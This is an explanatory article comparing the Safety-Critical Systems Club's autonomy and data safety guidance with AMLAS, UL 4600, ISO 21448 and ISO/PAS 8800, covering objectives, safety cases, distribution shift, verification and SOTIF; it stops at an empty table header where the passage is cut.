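# Safety-Critical Systems Club guidance on autonomy and data compared with UL 4600, AMLAS, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

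## What do the two SCSC documents ask for, and what was Mike Parsons's part in them?

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a British professional network for engineers, academics, tool suppliers and regulators who work on system safety. Its working groups write guidance that the club publishes free of charge. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153, the "autonomy guidance") sets out what developers should be able to show about systems that make decisions without direct human control, especially those that rely on machine learning. *Data Safety Guidance* (SCSC-127, the "data guidance") covers data whose faults could contribute to harm, whether or not the system uses machine learning.

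Both documents are for people who have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give a pattern for a safety case that starts from the claim that the system is safe enough throughout its operational life. They divide this into the claim that the system is safe within the conditions its developers have defined for it and the claim that it stays safe when it goes outside them. To support the first claim, developers argue that they have found the hazardous scenarios and dealt with them. The argument then continues down through the design until each claim rests on test results, analyses or other evidence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) reports growing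 interest in safety cases for AI and treats them as a shared way of managing safety, not merely as documents.

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers break a system requirement into smaller ones until each is precise enough to code against, and an assessor can trace the code back through them. Machine learning replaces the most detailed requirements with training data, which, as the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) explains in the third edition of the autonomy guidance, encodes them only implicitly, as examples of inputs and desired outputs. Nobody can review those requirements directly, so developers have to argue that the data represents the behaviour they want. Engineers can also measure how many statements and branches of ordinary code their tests have exercised, but counting which neurons fire in a network gives no direct equivalent. A classifier can also give a wrong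 output with high confidence, which leaves the rest of the system with no sign that anything has failed.

Four other frameworks cover related topics. UL 4600, from Underwriters Laboratories, is a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a method for building the safety argument for a machine-learned component. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

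### Who wrote what

Mike Parsons leads the group that writes the data guidance and is one of many contributors to the autonomy guidance. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Initiative* page lists him as chair of the Data Safety Initiative Working Group (DSIWG), which first met in January 2013 and scheduled its 99th meeting for June 2026. He is also the club's director and chairs its Service Assurance group. The data guidance credits every edition to "The DSIWG Team", not to Parsons alone.

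A different body, the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), wrote the autonomy guidance. Its 2022 edition lists 33 contributors, including Parsons, who was then at the company CGI. He is not on the Safety Critical Systems Club's separate list of contributors to earlier editions. He is also not named as an author of the 2020 edition, which the University of York catalogues as Alexander, Asgari and colleagues (2020), *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. The 2022 list does not record who wrote which part, and the club says that a contributor need not agree with the whole document.

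Parsons also co-wrote SACE, a separate York method that is likely to be confused with the SCSC autonomy guidance because both deal with autonomous systems. Hawkins and colleagues recommend SCSC-153B, the 2022 edition of the SCSC guidance, as complementary reading.

### How the autonomy guidance works

The group settled its approach early, and Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) described it on the group's behalf in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*. The group would set objectives and let developers choose how to meet them, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does. It would not impose its own development lifecycle or repeat established safety practice, which it said would waste readers' time. The guidance is deliberately incomplete, so developers also need a safety management system and ordinary engineering standards. It contains very little on the law and nothing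 on staff competence.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club sorts the objectives into three levels. The computation level concerns the software and hardware that turn an input into an output, and the work there is mostly preventing faults. The autonomy architecture connects computations to the wider system and tolerates their faults. The platform is the finished product, such as a car or a diagnostic application, and its objectives concern what it should and should not do.

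| Level | Example in a self-driving car | Projections | Live objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Route planning | Experience, task, algorithm, software, hardware | 19 |
| Autonomy architecture | Sensor health checks, sanity checks on the route | Tolerance, information provision, adaptation | 11 |
| Platform | The car | Behavioural specification, interacting items, people, environment | 14 |

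That makes 44 objectives in the 2022 edition. Counting by the platform codes would give 45, but the group deleted PLT1-3 after using the guidance on projects, because a slight rewording of PLT1-2, on defining acceptably safe behaviour, had made it unnecessary.

A "projection" is a viewpoint that the group used to find objectives. Looking at a computation from the viewpoint of "experience", for instance, means looking at its training data, or its training environment in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. Projections overlap, and users need not organise their work around them. The club expects evidence that each objective has been met, or a reasoned argument that a particular objective needs only light treatment. The group provides a discussion and some example techniques for each objective, but none of the techniques are mandatory.

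### One objective, from statement to evidence

Objective COM1-4 reads, "Adverse effects arising from distribution shift are protected against." Distribution shift is a meaningful difference between the inputs a model meets in use and the data its developers worked with. It matters because training data defines the conditions in which a model can operate safely, as well as encoding the behaviour its developers want. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects developers to consider possible changes both in the inputs and in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. In one of its examples, a diagnostic system takes doctors' notes as an input. If the doctors learn that the word "unusual" influences the algorithm, they may start to write their notes differently, which changes the inputs.

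Most of the advice under COM1-4 is about detecting shifts between training and operational data. Any detector is statistical, so developers have to trade false alarms against missed shifts. A plain comparison of the two datasets can give a false alarm when developers have deliberately added extra examples of rare but important events to the training set. It can also miss a real shift. For example, if a set of values is symmetrical around zero and every sign flips, the statistics look the same even though the meaning has changed.

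The group seems to have softened its position on how closely operational data should match development data. In 2018 Alexander and colleagues used a fictitious medical imaging system as an example and wanted its operational images to be statistically indistinguishable from the development data. They listed this among the problems "we are quite close to solving", but added that nobody had yet determined how to do it adequately in a safety-critical context. The 2022 text warns against too rigid a statistical test, because a useful model has to generalise to new inputs.

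An appendix to the 2022 edition gives examples of the evidence a developer might produce. At the "Basic" level, the developer summarises the data well enough to detect a shift across multiple inputs. At "Very High", the summary must also allow detection on a single input, and tests must confirm that the detection methods are adequate. COM1-4 covers only detection. Requirements for the response are mainly at other levels. For example, ARC1-2 requires the autonomy architecture to tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with the training inputs.

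The "Basic" and "Very High" levels illustrate tailoring, which means matching effort to criticality. Developers assign a criticality level to each computation, architecture and platform separately, and they justify both the levels and the relationship between them. A low-criticality computation can be part of a high-criticality platform, for instance if a high-integrity subsystem monitors it. The Safety Critical Systems Club applies all 44 objectives to every system and varies only the effort and the amount of evidence, whereas some standards excuse less critical systems from certain objectives. Developers who leave out a technique that could plausibly have added confidence should record the omission and the reason, which has to be very strong for a highly critical system. The group put the tables for the two levels in an appendix because it has less confidence in this illustration than in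 the objectives.

### Editions and standing

Alexander, Ashmore, Banks and colleagues (2019) issued the first edition of *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* as a "draft for discussion". It covered only the computation level, which the group thought outsiders would find easiest to engage with. The 2020 edition added the other two levels. SCSC-153B followed in 2022, with the tailoring advice, material on reinforcement learning and a comparison with AMLAS to accompany the one with UL 4600. The Safety Critical Systems Club published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* in February 2024 with the same stated aim and scope, and no later edition appears to have come out. Readers are still more likely to meet SCSC-153B, because the group's page presents it as the current document and the July 2026 version of SACE cites it.

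The group had derived its objectives from theory, and in 2019 nobody had yet used them. By 2022 several projects had, but the Safety Critical Systems Club still wrote that the objectives had a much stronger justification in theory than in practice, and it did not judge them "proven through use". It also conceded that in many cases it was unclear how best to meet an objective or how to demonstrate that it had been met.

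Two years later, in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), a file of supporting material, the group explained that it had removed the comparisons with other frameworks from the main document because confidence in that document's content had been established. The comparisons show that the objectives cover much the same topics as the other frameworks. This gives some reassurance that no important topic is missing, but it is weaker evidence than a record of systems that followed the guidance and proved safe.

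### How the data guidance works

The data group argues that safety practice and standards pay too little attention to data, as distinct from software and hardware. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) acknowledges that, strictly speaking, data cannot cause harm. But mistakes in data, or inappropriate uses of it, have contributed to aircraft attempting to take off from the wrong runway, ships running aground and patients receiving more radiation than planned.

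Version 4.0 (February 2026) is a major rewrite in three volumes. Volume 1 is normative and contains the requirements an organisation must address to claim conformance. Volume 2 is informative and suggests ways of meeting them. Volume 3 is discursive, with background and a summary of past accidents. The underlying process is largely unchanged, but some formerly optional material is now normative, so an organisation that conformed to an earlier version cannot assume that it conforms to this one.

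Six principles underlie the requirements:

1. Define data safety requirements that address what the data contributes to system hazards.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements as engineers break them down into more detailed ones.
3. Satisfy the requirements.
4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that arises from the system's use of data.
5. Make the confidence in all of this proportionate to the data's contribution to system risk.
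6. Maintain the principles through every change, reuse, redeployment and repurposing.

The first five adapt the "4+1" principles of software safety assurance that Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly published in 2013. Four of those cover requirements and hazards, and the other covers confidence. The data group added the sixth. Principles 1 and 4 can look alike, and the group distinguishes them with the example of a ship's chart display. A hazard can arise there even when the chart data is correct, because the display drops small features when it zooms out, just when the crew needs to know about them.

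The autonomy group also considered the 4+1 principles, in a version that other authors had revised for machine learning, but built its computation level on a framework by J. M. Faria instead. The five projections come from that framework. The two documents read differently largely because of this choice. The data guidance follows requirements from hazard to evidence, while the autonomy guidance goes through the technology part by part.

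The Safety Critical Systems Club sets 50 objectives under the six principles and pairs most of the objectives with a document or record that the organisation should produce. To claim conformance with a "shall", the organisation must provide evidence that it conforms. A "should" allows valid exceptions if the organisation understands, documents and approves the implications. A "may" is optional and needs no justification. Forty-seven of the objectives are "shall", and the three "should" objectives concern reviewing past accidents, using field or historical evidence where it exists, and learning from operation.

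Much of the practical work depends on data properties, which are characteristics that could lead to harm if the data lost them. Volume 1 lists 24, including completeness, accuracy and timeliness, and says that the list is not exhaustive. "Accessibility" means that only those who should see the data can see it, and the "Goldilocks" property means that there is neither too much data nor too little. The group illustrates the Goldilocks property with a failed transceiver that filled a high-speed data bus with random noise. The receivers had error checks designed to catch occasional errors, but with so much noise, several apparently valid messages got through every second, and the resulting behaviour was potentially lethal.

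Whether a property has been lost depends on how the data is used, since data that is timely for one purpose may be stale for another. An organisation begins by identifying its data artefacts, which are items or collections of data that are useful to consider together. It links risks to those artefacts and their properties, then assigns data safety assurance levels (DSALs), which indicate how rigorously it must demonstrate the relevant properties. It must justify the levels, carry them down through the design, and choose methods and tools to match. The properties apply equally to machine-learning training sets and railway signalling layouts.

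The data guidance supplements other standards. If another applicable standard sets its own data objectives, those take precedence unless the regulator or safety duty holder agrees otherwise. The autonomy guidance refers readers to the data guidance under PLT4-2, on awareness of the platform's surroundings, for help with information from outside the platform, such as maps. Volume 1 of the data guidance mentions the club's Safe AI Working Group as a related group, but its bibliography does not include the autonomy guidance.

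## How does the autonomy guidance line up with AMLAS and UL 4600?

In the 2022 edition, the autonomy group compared its guidance with AMLAS (Appendix E) and UL 4600 (Appendix F). It concluded that the guidance suitably covers the topics in AMLAS and that the comparison with UL 4600 reveals no significant omissions. Both findings are fair on topic coverage, but they are a much weaker guide to whether work done for one framework would satisfy another, because the group did not compare how much evidence each one requires.

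### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for assuring a machine-learned component, such as the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car. Developers work through the stages alongside ordinary development and return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

In Stage 1, scoping, the developers work out which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet. The engineers responsible for the whole system have already produced those requirements. In one example, a detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, and locate them correctly, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement would be the same whatever technology the component used, but it can be less demanding if a conventional component provides a backup.

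In stage 2 the developers turn this into requirements they can measure on a model. A performance requirement might be that the detector places a pedestrian within five pixels of the true position, and a robustness requirement might be that it recognises people whatever their pose. AMLAS makes both kinds compulsory. General accuracy is a poor substitute, because some errors are much more dangerous than others. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph. Domain experts then review the requirements, or the developers simulate a system that meets them, to check that they would produce safe behaviour.

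Stage 3 covers the data, which developers divide into sets for development, internal testing and verification. In stage 4 they train candidate models, test them on the internal test data, choose one and log their reasons. The choice often involves a trade-off, since the candidate that is best at recognising one class of object may be worse at recognising another.

In Stage 5, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers verify the model. They keep the verification data hidden from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the model to pass those particular samples without fixing the general weakness. The verifiers can test the model or use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that it has a specified property. A proof is useful only if the property is meaningful in the real world. An engineer who knows that a classification survives small changes in pixel values,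 for instance, still knows little about how the model will perform in rain.

In stage 6, the developers integrate the component and test the system in realistic scenarios. They assume the model will sometimes be wrong and design the system to tolerate its errors, for example by taking the majority result from several camera frames. They also monitor whether their earlier assumptions still hold. If they developed a detector for use in daylight, the car might measure the light level and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

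### What an argument pattern looks like

At the end of each stage, the developers fill in an argument pattern, a reusable template for part of a safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain that patterns save effort and spread good practice, but that reusing an argument in the wrong context can be dangerous. The patterns therefore have blanks, marked by curly brackets, for the details of each system. York draws the patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical notation whose standard is published by the SCSC.

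Here is a simplified version of the stage 5 pattern in words:

- Claim: the model satisfies {a machine-learning safety requirement}.
  - Claim: the verifiers worked independently of the developers. Evidence: the verification log.
  - Strategy: argue from testing, formal verification or both, and justify the combination.
    - Claim, for testing: the model satisfies the requirement on the verification data. Evidence: the test results.
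      - Claim: the test platform and environment are close enough to the operational ones.
    - Claim, for formal verification: the model satisfies properties that capture the requirement. Evidence: the verification results.
      - Claim: the formal model represents the learnt model well enough, and the assumptions about the system and its environment hold.

For the pedestrian detector, the developers would put the five-pixel requirement in the top claim and attach their own results below it, then do the same for every other requirement. The top claim also appears at the bottom of the stage 2 pattern, which links the patterns into a single argument for the component.

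This helps an assessor see what each piece of evidence is for and where the argument still needs work. Hawkins and colleagues do not develop the claims about the test platform and the formal model further, so developers have to support those claims themselves. The whole argument also depends on an explicit assumption that the system engineers gave the component the right requirements, which only the safety case for the whole system can justify.

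### Mapping AMLAS to the SCSC objectives

In Appendix E, the Safety Critical Systems Club matches the objectives of each AMLAS stage with some of its own objectives on the same subject.

| AMLAS stage | Related SCSC objectives | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | PLT1-2, PLT1-4, PLT4-1, ARC1-1, ARC1-4, COM2-1 to COM2-3 | Safe behaviour, faults and misuse, environment, failed inputs, attacks, requirements, performance measures |
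| 2. Safety requirements | As stage 1, plus ARC1-5, ARC2-1, COM2-6, COM3-1, COM4-1, COM5-1 | Adds incorrect outputs, information for the wider system, test environment, choice of algorithm, software and hardware standards |
| 3. Data management | COM1-1 to COM1-4 | Acquisition, pre-processing, required behaviour, distribution shift |
| 4. Model learning | COM2-1 to COM2-3, COM2-5, COM3-1 | Requirements, performance measures, verification coverage, choice of algorithm |
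| 5. Verification | As stage 4, plus COM1-4 | Adds distribution shift |
| 6. Deployment | ARC1-1, ARC1-5, ARC2-1, PLT1-2, PLT1-4 to PLT1-6 | Failed inputs, incorrect outputs, information for the wider system, safe behaviour, faults, verification, monitoring in operation |

AMLAS has 18 objectives. The SCSC group set aside six because they concern the construction of arguments, so its finding that its guidance "suitably" covers AMLAS applies only to the other 12. The exclusion reflects the main difference between the two documents. AMLAS prescribes a lifecycle and supplies the structure of the argument, while the SCSC guidance describes evidence that should support an argument and lets developers choose the argument's form and the order of their work. Developers who use only the SCSC guidance therefore still have to design the argument.

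The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) guidance and AMLAS both cover verification, but they differ on how separate the verification data must be. The SCSC notes that its guidance does not specifically distinguish model development from model verification, so it refers readers back to its comments on AMLAS stage 4. AMLAS requires verifiers to log the steps they took to keep their data from the developers. Under the SCSC's definitions, a separate set of verification data only "may" support independent assurance, and it can overlap with the data the developers used, so a project could follow those definitions and still fail AMLAS stage 5.

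In other places the group understated the overlap. Its entry for deployment omits ARC1-2, which covers tolerating inputs that do not fit the training inputs, although Stage 6 of AMLAS includes closely related work. For example, that stage includes monitoring whether operational inputs stay close to the training data and designing the system to cope with erroneous inputs.

The group also asked only whether its guidance covers AMLAS, not whether AMLAS covers its guidance. The mapping includes 21 of the 44 SCSC objectives, none of them from the projections on people, interacting items or adaptation. This does not prove that AMLAS neglects those subjects, because the group often gave examples rather than full lists, and Hawkins and colleagues do tell developers to consider human oversight. But they limit AMLAS to the machine-learned component and say that nobody should use it in isolation, so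 it is not surprising that much of the SCSC's platform-level guidance has no counterpart in AMLAS.

York researchers McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) write in *The Safety of Autonomy* that generic frameworks such as the SCSC guidance generally lack objective criteria for judging compliance. The group includes five of AMLAS's six authors, so they have a competing method to promote, but the criticism has some force because the SCSC uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" and expects developers to justify their own interpretations. AMLAS is more specific about which activities a developer must carry out and which records to keep. However, it takes acceptable risk targets from the system safety process rather than setting them itself.

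### Later work on AMLAS

Version 1 of AMLAS concentrates on offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues suggested that parts of it, particularly those on requirements and data, might also help with reinforcement learning. A York team that included Hawkins later produced an extension for this purpose, AMLAS-RL. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents it for systems that combine computing with physical processes. The SCSC had added material on reinforcement learning three years earlier, and reworded ARC1-2 because the old wording assumed supervised learning.

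The main method still deals primarily with offline supervised learning in its 2025 journal version. Paterson and colleagues say they are concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers rather than generative AI such as large language models.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page links to case studies that apply AMLAS to satellite wildfire detection, automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and a system that supports decisions on sepsis treatment. It also offers a prototype tool that assembles the safety case as developers work through the stages. The case studies show that people can use the method in quite different fields, but they are not evidence that systems built with it have fewer accidents.

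### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous product, and the developer's main task is to produce a complete safety case. According to UL, the safety case must include essentially everything needed to assure the safety of the vehicle, including any other support that contributes to it. AMLAS produces an argument for a single component, which then has to fit into a larger safety case.

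UL 4600 specifies the topics a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, tool qualification, data integrity, human interaction and the product's lifecycle. Developers can choose their own technology and design process. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or define pass/fail criteria for safety, so the complaint about objective criteria also partly applies to it. An assessor can check whether the safety case covers a required topic, but the developer still has to propose and defend the level of safety.

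UL 4600 provides long lists of prompts to help developers avoid overlooking something. Each prompt is an issue to consider in the safety case, and its grade, from "mandatory" down to "recommended", determines how much freedom a developer has to leave it out. UL wrote the lists mainly for light road vehicles carrying passengers or cargo. Many of the prompts suit other autonomous systems, but UL did not specifically try to provide extensive lists for them. The SCSC wrote for a wider range of products, including medical diagnosis systems, so its advice is less specific. For example, UL 4600 lists animals, whereas the SCSC leaves developers to decide which parts of the environment matter.

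UL 4600 also has a section on assessing conformance, which covers the independence of the assessment. Developers need not use UL or any other third-party service, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* describes a trusted third party as crucial for safety, but the company sells third-party assessments.

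Developers must also define safety performance indicators and keep monitoring them after assessment. These measurements show whether claims in the safety case still hold when the product is in use. One might be how often a car passes too close to a cyclist. Wagner and Carlan (2024), of Edge Case Research, which developed UL 4600 with UL, explain that autonomous vehicles operate in complex and unpredictable surroundings, so premises that were true when the developers wrote the safety case may later become false.

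UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020 and the second in March 2022. The third, which adds autonomous trucking, appears to be the current edition. Developers are still using the standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats it as a complement to ISO 21448 and other road-vehicle standards.

### Testing the comparison with UL 4600

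In Appendix F, the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) went through 13 sections of UL 4600 and looked for its objectives or projections on the same topics. It found related material for most sections, but its guidance excludes the structure, content and presentation of the safety case, later updates to it, and the assessment of conformance to UL 4600. The SCSC also has no objective for system-level engineering processes, because the group did not want to duplicate general standards.

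The group acknowledged that its guidance was less explicit than UL 4600 in other areas:

- UL 4600 steps through the lifecycle from requirements to disposal, while the SCSC deals with parts of the lifecycle under separate objectives.
- UL 4600 covers commercial off-the-shelf components by name. The SCSC avoids the term because some readers might not realise that it can include open-source frameworks and pre-trained models.
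- UL 4600 puts more emphasis on demonstrating safety continually. The nearest SCSC objective is PLT1-6, on monitoring the platform in operation, with support from objectives at the other two levels.
- UL 4600 says more about data moving to, from and within the product, and about safety when the product is not operating, such as during maintenance.

The reason for avoiding the term "off-the-shelf" is not very convincing, because a definition would have solved the problem. Developers who start from somebody else's pre-trained model need to know what evidence to obtain about it. The appendix points them to ARC1-4, on adversarial attempts to disrupt a computation, and PLT3-4, which the group also links to security, but a model can be unsuitable even if nobody has tampered with it.

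The gap on continual demonstration is more important because the guidance also leaves out updates to the safety case. A team could follow PLT1-6, discover a new hazard in operation and deal with it, yet find nothing in the SCSC document about revising the safety case. The group could reasonably expect other standards to fill this gap. But it found no "significant omissions" after allowing for intentional differences in scope, so its finding does not mean that the guidance contains everything in UL 4600. The SCSC warns that complying with either document does not guarantee compliance with the other.

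Appendix F is also too coarse to show everything the two documents share. The group observed that UL 4600 covers training data in its section on autonomy functions, but did not link that section to any of the four SCSC objectives on data. The guidance plainly covers training data, so the omission is in the comparison. This suggests that the group was looking for missing subjects at a high level rather than checking requirements one by one.

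The comparison was already out of date when the 2022 edition of the guidance came out. The group used a draft of UL 4600 dated 2 October 2019, although UL had published the finished standard almost two years before the guidance appeared. The second edition of UL 4600 then revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) also lists a new requirement that an authorised operator or occupant must be able to get out safely on demand. Appendix F doesn't show whether the SCSC objectives address these changes.

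When the Safety Critical Systems Club moved both comparisons to a separate file in February 2024, it said it would not update them as the other frameworks changed, though members would continue to look out for new standards informally. The file matches the 2022 edition of the guidance, not the fourth edition, which the club released a day after the file.

### Citations and shared authors

The people who wrote the SCSC guidance also carried out the comparisons, and some of them helped write or review AMLAS. Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, is listed as a contributor to SCSC-153B. Four other contributors, Rob Ashmore, Mike Parsons, Roger Rivett and Mark Sujan, reviewed an early draft of AMLAS. This probably helped the group understand AMLAS correctly, but it also makes agreement between the two documents weaker evidence than agreement between documents written by separate groups.

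The citations go both ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite the 2020 edition of the SCSC guidance in three places in AMLAS: as guidance to use alongside it, as introductory reading on assurance, and as a source of further advice on deployment. SACE has recommended SCSC-153B since the University of York first issued the method in July 2022. It recommends UL 4600 in the same sentence, though both York documents misprint the number as "UL4000". Again, the recommendation of SCSC-153B is not an outside endorsement, since Hawkins, Parsons and Rob Alexander co-wrote SACE and contributed to SCSC-153B.

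The evidence of a link from UL 4600 to the SCSC is weaker. UL's summary of the standard lists several other safety standards that developers may use with it, including ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, but not the SCSC guidance. A summary need not list every reference, so it is unclear whether the current edition cites the SCSC.

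## What do ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover that the autonomy guidance does not?

ISO 21448 gives developers a process for finding situations where a fault-free vehicle is dangerous and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The autonomy guidance has objectives on many of the same subjects but no equivalent process. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in more detail than ISO 21448 does, so it has more in common with the guidance.

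### A hazard without a fault

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is heading towards a low sun. The camera meets its specification and the software has no bugs, but glare washes out part of the image, so the detector misses a pedestrian and the car does not brake.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, addresses faults that make a system deviate from its intended functionality, such as a dead camera or a programming error. According to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is itself safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such a fault. It applies to systems that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation, whether or not they use machine learning.

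The camera's inability to cope with glare is a "functional insufficiency", meaning a weakness in a system's performance or specification. Failing to specify what the car should do when glare blinds the camera would be another. The low sun is the triggering condition, which activates the weakness. The camera has the same weakness at midday, but it does no harm then. Even at sunset, an accident happens only if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

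ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse. A driver who uses a motorway function in a town may cause the car to miss a stop sign. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car fails to correct its mistake but does not cause it. In that case, both the car's perception and the camera that should have detected the sleeping driver may need fixing. The standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of the system.

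### The ISO 21448 process

Developers specify the function, identify its hazards and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. In one of ISO's examples, they derive a reasonable accident rate from traffic statistics. In another, they compare an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers can already handle.

They then look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and estimate whether the system would respond acceptably. If not, they modify the function. For the low sun, they might add a radar, stop the function from operating in strong glare or hand control back to the driver. They update the specification after each change and repeat the analysis.

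ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The developers have considered low sun, and the car copes with it | The developers know that low sun can hide a pedestrian |
| **Unknown** | The developers have not considered low sun, but the car copes with it | The developers have not considered low sun, and it can hide a pedestrian |

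The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. If a test drive reveals the problem with low sun, the scenario becomes known, and a successful modification makes it non-hazardous. In verification, developers check sensing, planning and actuation, then the integrated system, against the known hazardous scenarios. In validation, they look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance through long-term road testing, and estimate the risk from those they have not found.

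Since nobody can list the unknown scenarios, developers set a validation target, a measurable result that helps them argue that they have met an acceptance criterion. ISO gives the example of an endurance run of Y hours with no hazardous behaviour. Such targets can be demanding. For example, a criterion might allow one hazardous event per million kilometres. If events happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of driving N kilometres without one is e^(−λN). At the maximum permitted rate, that probability falls to 5% after about three million kilometres, so a team would have to drive that far without an event to be 95% confident that it had met the criterion.

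The test driving would also have to resemble customers' driving. A fleet that rarely drove near dawn or dusk could reach its target without encountering the pedestrian in the glare. If the developers then changed the detector, they would have to justify relying on kilometres driven with the old one.

The next steps are to recommend whether to release the system and then to monitor it in use. ISO added the clause on operation in 2022, when it turned an earlier specification into a full standard. The clause covers what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve problems.

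ISO 21448 still leaves developers to decide how safe is safe enough. Its examples use X and Y in place of numbers, and it defines unreasonable risk in terms of society's moral concepts. McDermid and colleagues criticised the SCSC guidance for lacking objective compliance criteria, but they also describe standards of this type as generally goal-setting, with assessment methods given only in broad terms.

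### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The scope of ISO 21448 already includes weaknesses in AI algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives more specific guidance on AI elements of a vehicle, such as a trained model. It covers "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors in those elements.

This list in ISO/PAS 8800 combines, for the AI element, the kinds of problem that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 address. "Output insufficiency" is the ISO 21448 term for what happens when a triggering condition activates a weakness in one element, as when the detector fails to report the pedestrian. Systematic errors and random hardware errors correspond to the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. Those two standards still apply to the wider system.

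For the pedestrian detector, developers would turn the vehicle's safety needs into requirements for the model, with metrics and thresholds. They would then choose a type of AI, an architecture and development measures to meet those requirements. A 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* has clauses on these subjects and on data. The published document describes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use in their assurance argument. It focuses on machine learning in general, not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

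A publicly available specification (PAS) is a document that ISO publishes to meet an urgent need, before it has the broader agreement required for an International Standard. ISO has to convert or withdraw it within six years. ISO 21448 was first published as a PAS in 2019. Both kinds of document are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO is now revising both documents. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, according to the project record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which also lists two abandoned attempts to split it into parts. In October 2026 ISO registered two new projects to develop full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements and an AI safety lifecycle, and leave details on methods such as machine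 learning to later parts.

DIN, the German standards body, lists two supporting projects that began in June 2026: *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, with the same scope as the first. Until ISO finishes this work, developers should use the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800.

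According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a United Nations working group on AI in vehicles included ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 in its April 2026 reading list, but being on the list does not make any of them a legal requirement.

### What the SCSC says about SOTIF

The 2022 edition of the autonomy guidance mentions SOTIF in one sentence. It is in Appendix B, where the Safety Critical Systems Club checks its computation-level objectives against a published list of gaps in ISO 26262. The Club notes there that ISO 26262 addresses only malfunctions and that machine learning also requires developers to consider SOTIF. ISO 21448 is not in the guidance's references, and none of the comparison appendices covers it. The full standard came out a few months after the guidance, but the 2019 version had been available for about three years.

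The SCSC group knew about the underlying idea. One framework it considered, by Simon Burton and colleagues, starts from the claim that the risk from "functional insufficiencies" in object detection is acceptable. Another, from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, has separate claims for intended behaviour, malfunctions and malicious attacks. The group placed intended behaviour and malfunctions under the same projection, behavioural specification.

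As a result, the objectives cover the low-sun problem only indirectly. Under PLT4-1, developers should understand the relevant parts of the environment, and under ARC1-5, the system should tolerate incorrect outputs. PLT1-4 requires safe behaviour despite faults, failures and misuse, but no objective specifically requires a search for hazards that arise without any of these. A careful team would probably look for such hazards anyway, but a team used to working with ISO 26262 might not.

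The abstract of the fourth edition of the Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance (February 2024) does not mention SOTIF. It gives no clear sign of a change from earlier editions, though an abstract could easily leave the topic out.

### Comparing the SCSC objectives with ISO 21448

The comparison below is original analysis, which neither the SCSC nor ISO has endorsed.

| SCSC objective | Nearest steps in ISO 21448 | Main difference |
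|---|---|---|
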